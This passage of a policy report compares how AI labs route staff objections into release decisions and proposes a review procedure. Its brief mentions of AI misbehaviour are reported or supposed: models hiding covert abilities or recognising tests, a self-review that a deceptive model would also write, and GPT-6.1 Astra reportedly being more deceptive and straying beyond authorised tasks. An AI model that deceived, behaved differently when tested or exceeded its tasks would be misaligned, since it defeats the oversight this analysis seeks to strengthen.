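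Timing is another weakness, because Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each model. A report's cutoff date can be up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after the cutoff could wait about seven months for its first full report. The company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy does not commit the company to sending staff feedback to the board with that analysis.

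Outside reviewers' comments can also arrive too late. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt. The comments could appear as late as 37 days after the directors received the report. Reviewers must address whether they disagree with any of the key claims, and why, so they can't hide a serious disagreement in general praise. Anthropic intends to work towards having the outside review finished before the board and the trust begin theirs, which would make any disagreement much more useful.

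| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When a review takes place | Before a deployment that could plausibly cross a danger threshold | Every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of much more capable models |
| Where staff criticism goes | To the report's writers, or through the reporting channels | To the chief executive and the scaling officer, then the board and the trust |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the scaling officer |
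| Power above them | The board can reverse the decision | The board and the trust must approve if marginal risk is a major reason |
| Outside opinion | Optional | Required for some reports, and must address disagreements |
| Written answer to an objector | Not required | Not required |

Google DeepMind's rules are less detailed on this point. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council were to approve the company's response to a dangerous capability. The framework did not explain how a council settles disagreements among its members.

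### Claude reviews the case for trusting Claude

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an unusual review, written by Claude, of the company's argument. The section covers the risk that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, and mainly concerns Mythos 5 and another model called Model 2. Anthropic argues that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely, but lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, or may recognise more often that they are being tested. Claude's review follows the overall assessment.

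Claude can read the whole report quickly, but the report is about whether Claude models can be trusted. If they can't, a reassuring review is worthless, because a deceptive model would write one too. Claude may also share the assumptions of the company that trained it. Specific criticisms are more useful because people can check them without trusting Claude. For example, if Claude noticed that a test covered only short tasks, an engineer could confirm that in an hour. Anthropic should therefore treat the review as a source of possible objections, answer each of them, and give Claude's approval almost no weight. It could also ask other companies' models to review the report, although research on correlated errors suggests that they would miss some of the same faults.

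### Three decisions to wait

Both companies delayed important work in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Under the 2025 framework, a model crosses that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had promised to stop developing such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

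OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety. These steps followed the Hugging Face incident.

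In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

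On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

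These decisions show that large labs can wait under commercial pressure, but they show little about minority concerns. The public explanations cover an incident, test results and the general pace of progress, but not whether anyone objected before the tests came back, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or what Anthropic's staff wrote in their feedback. With GPT-6.1 Astra, nearly everyone may have favored waiting once they saw the test results. The GPT-4o launch was a harder case because the numbers looked good and only a few people were uneasy. A lab could make its delays far more informative by publishing when someone first raised the problem and how many objections were unresolved when it decided.

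Specialists' place in the company also matters. In August, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Specialists who work beside the people building a model may notice a fault sooner, but objecting is harder if those people also write their performance reviews, so a reporting line to the head of safety is worth keeping.

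### How many objections should it take?

Suppose seven reviewers judge a model independently. Each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a serious fault if the model has one, and a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm if it doesn't. The results depend heavily on how many objections the lab requires before it acts.

| Objections required | Faulty models caught | Sound models stopped |
|---|---|---|
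| 1 | 92% | 30% |
| 2 | 67% | 4% |
| 3 | 35% | 0.4% |
| 4 (a majority) | 13% | 0.02% |

If seven reviewers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7^7, or 92 per cent. Majority rule does badly because most reviewers miss most faults, so four of them rarely notice the same one. Seven good reviewers who vote can therefore be less likely to catch a fault than any one of them alone.

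It would still be a mistake to reject a model because of one objection. Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault. If all seven reviewers are satisfied, the chance of a fault falls to about 1 per cent. If exactly one objects, it stays at about 10 per cent, because the other six reviewers' approval offsets the objection. If exactly two object, it rises to 46 per cent. A single objection therefore makes a fault about seven times as likely as no objections would, which is a good reason to check, but the model is still probably sound.

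Among 100 such models, acting on a single objection would catch about nine of the ten faulty ones and stop 27 of the 90 sound ones. Two days of further checks on each stopped model would be a small delay, but if the lab cancelled those releases instead, it would lose three sound models for every faulty one it caught and would soon abolish the rule.

Real reviewers are not independent, because they read the same summaries, attend the same meetings and may have trained under the same people. Suppose that half the time all seven rely on one summary and reach the same verdict, and the rest of the time they judge independently. A lab that acts on a single objection would then catch 61 per cent of faults instead of 92. Adding reviewers would hardly help, since even a hundred would catch only 65 per cent. The lab would gain more by giving reviewers different evidence, including raw transcripts,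 and collecting their judgements before they talk.

Sometimes only one person on the panel has the knowledge to notice a fault. Suppose this specialist has a 90 per cent chance of noticing it, while the other six members cannot recognise it and each have a 5 per cent chance of objecting by mistake. If the panel acts on a single objection, it catches the fault 93 per cent of the time. If it requires two, it catches the fault only 24 per cent of the time, almost always because someone else objected by mistake alongside the specialist. A rule that every objection needs a seconder would therefore miss most faults that only one member can recognise, even though the rule seems moderate.

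These numbers support two thresholds. One objection should delay the launch briefly and oblige the decision-maker to reply. Two objections from people who have examined the evidence justify a longer delay or a restriction. Neither should block a release permanently, because the number of objectors is only a rough guide to whether they are right, and a better test can settle that question.

### A procedure for a major release

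A lab could combine these thresholds with the mechanisms from earlier sections. No lab has published a trial of the full procedure, and the deadlines below are guesses that a lab should adjust after using them.

The lab needs an executive who will make the decision and a coordinator who does not report to that executive. It also needs seven reviewers, for example two people who have spent days talking to the model, a safety researcher, a security specialist, a clinician, someone who knows the lab's users in smaller countries, and an outside assessor. At least one reviewer should already have doubts about the release. The board's safety committee approves the panel so the executive cannot fill it with friends.

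| Working day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Reviewers | Each reads the evidence and privately writes down estimates, concerns and missing tests |
| 3 | Coordinator | Circulates every concern in its author's words, without names where possible |
| 4 | Reviewers and chair | Discuss the evidence for each concern before anyone recommends a decision |
| 5 | Any reviewer | Can file a formal objection |
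| 6 | Executive | Can decide, if nobody has objected |
| 6–7 | Executive | Answers a single objection in writing, and decides on day 8 |
| Up to 15 | Testers | Run further tests if two reviewers object, unless a restriction answers both of them |
| Two days after the decision | Board committee | Rules on any appeal |
| 30 days after launch | Someone outside the review | Compares the reviewers' estimates with what happened |

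An objection should state what harm the reviewer expects, who would suffer it, what supports the worry and what would settle it. An example conversation is enough support, even without measurements.

Suppose the reviewer who knows smaller markets asks the model 40 questions in Somali about doses of common medicines, and three of the answers are dangerous. The other reviewers have seen only an excellent average score across dozens of languages. Three bad answers are weak evidence, but if the true rate of dangerous answers were 2 per cent, three or more would appear in a set of 40 less than 5 per cent of the time. The reviewer objects. Over the next two days, the lab has Somali-speaking pharmacists check 400 more answers, and they find 22 dangerous ones.

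The executive could still launch the model and have it send Somali speakers who ask about doses to a pharmacist until the lab fixes the fault. Everyone else could use it as planned. If the pharmacists had found only one bad answer in 400, the executive could reasonably have released the model without restriction and explained why. Either way, the reply goes into the decision file next to the objection, and any summary for the board includes a sentence that the objector has approved.

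The executive should have more options than approving or rejecting the release. Otherwise, a reviewer who wants one safeguard has to oppose the whole release. If the executive has not decided by the deadline, the lab does not release the model.

An appeal should keep the launch on hold if the objection concerns deaths or harm that the lab could not undo. For lesser harms, the executive could release the model to a small share of users while the board's committee considers the appeal. The committee can overturn the executive's decision and must give the objector its reasons. This offers objectors more than the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's non-concurrence process does.

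### When there is no time

An emergency can require a lab either to stop a model or to release one, and the rules should make stopping easier. If a released model starts to do serious harm, any one of several people on a duty rota should be able to restrict it or restore the previous version at once. The executive should then review that decision within two working days. The lab should not punish honest mistakes, because people on duty who fear punishment will wait for permission.

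Withdrawing a model can also do harm, because a hospital may depend on it and some users may be attached to it. The person on duty should therefore use the narrowest measure that works, such as switching off one feature, and the lab should keep the previous version ready.

Urgent releases need a separate, limited procedure, because people who want to skip a review can easily call something urgent. If the lab needs to fix a security hole within hours, the executive and a safety lead from outside the product team could approve the fix together, after hearing objections orally and recording them the same day. The approval should cover only the fix and expire after seven days unless the panel confirms it. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group has a fast track for reports of severe risks that develop quickly. A lab should count how often it uses such a procedure, because if it releases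 every third model as an emergency, the ordinary procedure is too slow or managers are avoiding it.

### Objections to the procedure

The most obvious complaint is that competitors will not wait. At the false-alarm rates in the example, a single objection would delay 26 per cent of sound models by two days, and two or more objections would delay another 4 per cent by up to ten. That averages about one working day per release, before appeals. Companies that have held back models and training runs for weeks can accept this delay. It would be too long for the small updates that labs make constantly, so those need only a short check. But a product team could avoid the panel by splitting a large change into small updates. The coordinator should therefore compare each new version with the last one that had a full review, not with the version just before it.

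Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. The lab cannot publish an objection that explains how to build a weapon, and a reviewer with access to such material could leak it. But the decision-makers and the board's committee can read the full text privately. Anthropic already shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so secrecy is not a good reason to keep evidence from seven reviewers. The lab could tell the public how many objections there were, the general subject of each and what it did about them. A trusted outside assessor could confirm that the list is complete.

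Reviewers could also misuse their power, for example by objecting to every release to slow the company down or to win resources for a favourite project. The procedure limits the damage because a lone reviewer can cause only a short delay and needs new evidence to raise the same objection again. An honest reviewer in the example would raise a false alarm about once in 20 sound releases, so someone who objects to all 20 would stand out. Even so, managers should not use these figures in performance reviews, because doing so would teach reviewers to keep quiet. The board's committee can decline to reappoint someone who clearly abuses the role, and should explain why in writing.

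Stopping people from leaving the work to one another is harder. With seven reviewers, each may assume that somebody else has read the transcripts, and the executive may treat an uncontested review as permission to stop thinking. The coordinator should therefore make each reviewer responsible for part of the evidence, and the executive should sign a statement explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's training guidelines similarly make the senior leader of a run directly responsible for its safety case and include safety in performance assessments. Such accountability seems right for executives because they make the decision, but applying it to reviewers seems risky because they should be free to be wrong.

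The procedure has another weakness that better rules may not fix. An executive who badly wants to launch can write polite, empty replies to every objection, and a board that trusts the executive can reject every appeal. The lab would then have documented every step and still made the same bad decision. The comparison 30 days after launch gives the board some protection by showing which warnings came true, but it only helps with the next model.

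### Models used inside the lab

A model can do harm long before customers see it, so a review that begins shortly before the public launch misses the research and internal deployment stages. Staff may already let the model write code, run experiments or monitor other models, and it may have access to systems that no customer could reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates three stages: research, with sandboxes; internal deployment, with alignment tests and close monitoring; and external deployment, with protection against misuse at scale.

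Both companies' rules apply to some internal models. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that only staff use if those agents are substantially more capable than earlier ones. It requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that is highly capable at cyberattacks. Anthropic's risk reports must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports described, including any the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses such risks, and later to explain whether its decisions to use such models still look reasonable. Its August risk report describes a review before internal deployment.

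An analysis published 30 days after staff start using a new model is useful to outsiders, but an objector inside the company needs to be heard before that use begins. Once the model has been writing code for a month, it is hard to withdraw, and someone has to check what it wrote. The lab should therefore run a shorter version of the release procedure before it gives a new model to more than a small group of staff or lets it work without close supervision. Three reviewers and two days might be enough, with the same right to a written reply.

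Internal reviews have a conflict of interest that reviews of public releases mostly lack, because the reviewers may want the model for their own work. A researcher with a deadline has a personal reason to believe that a stronger assistant is safe. At least one of the three reviewers should therefore be someone who doesn't expect to use the model. The embedded evaluators who now work inside some labs are well placed to fill that role, and they can also check whether staff started using the model before anyone approved it.
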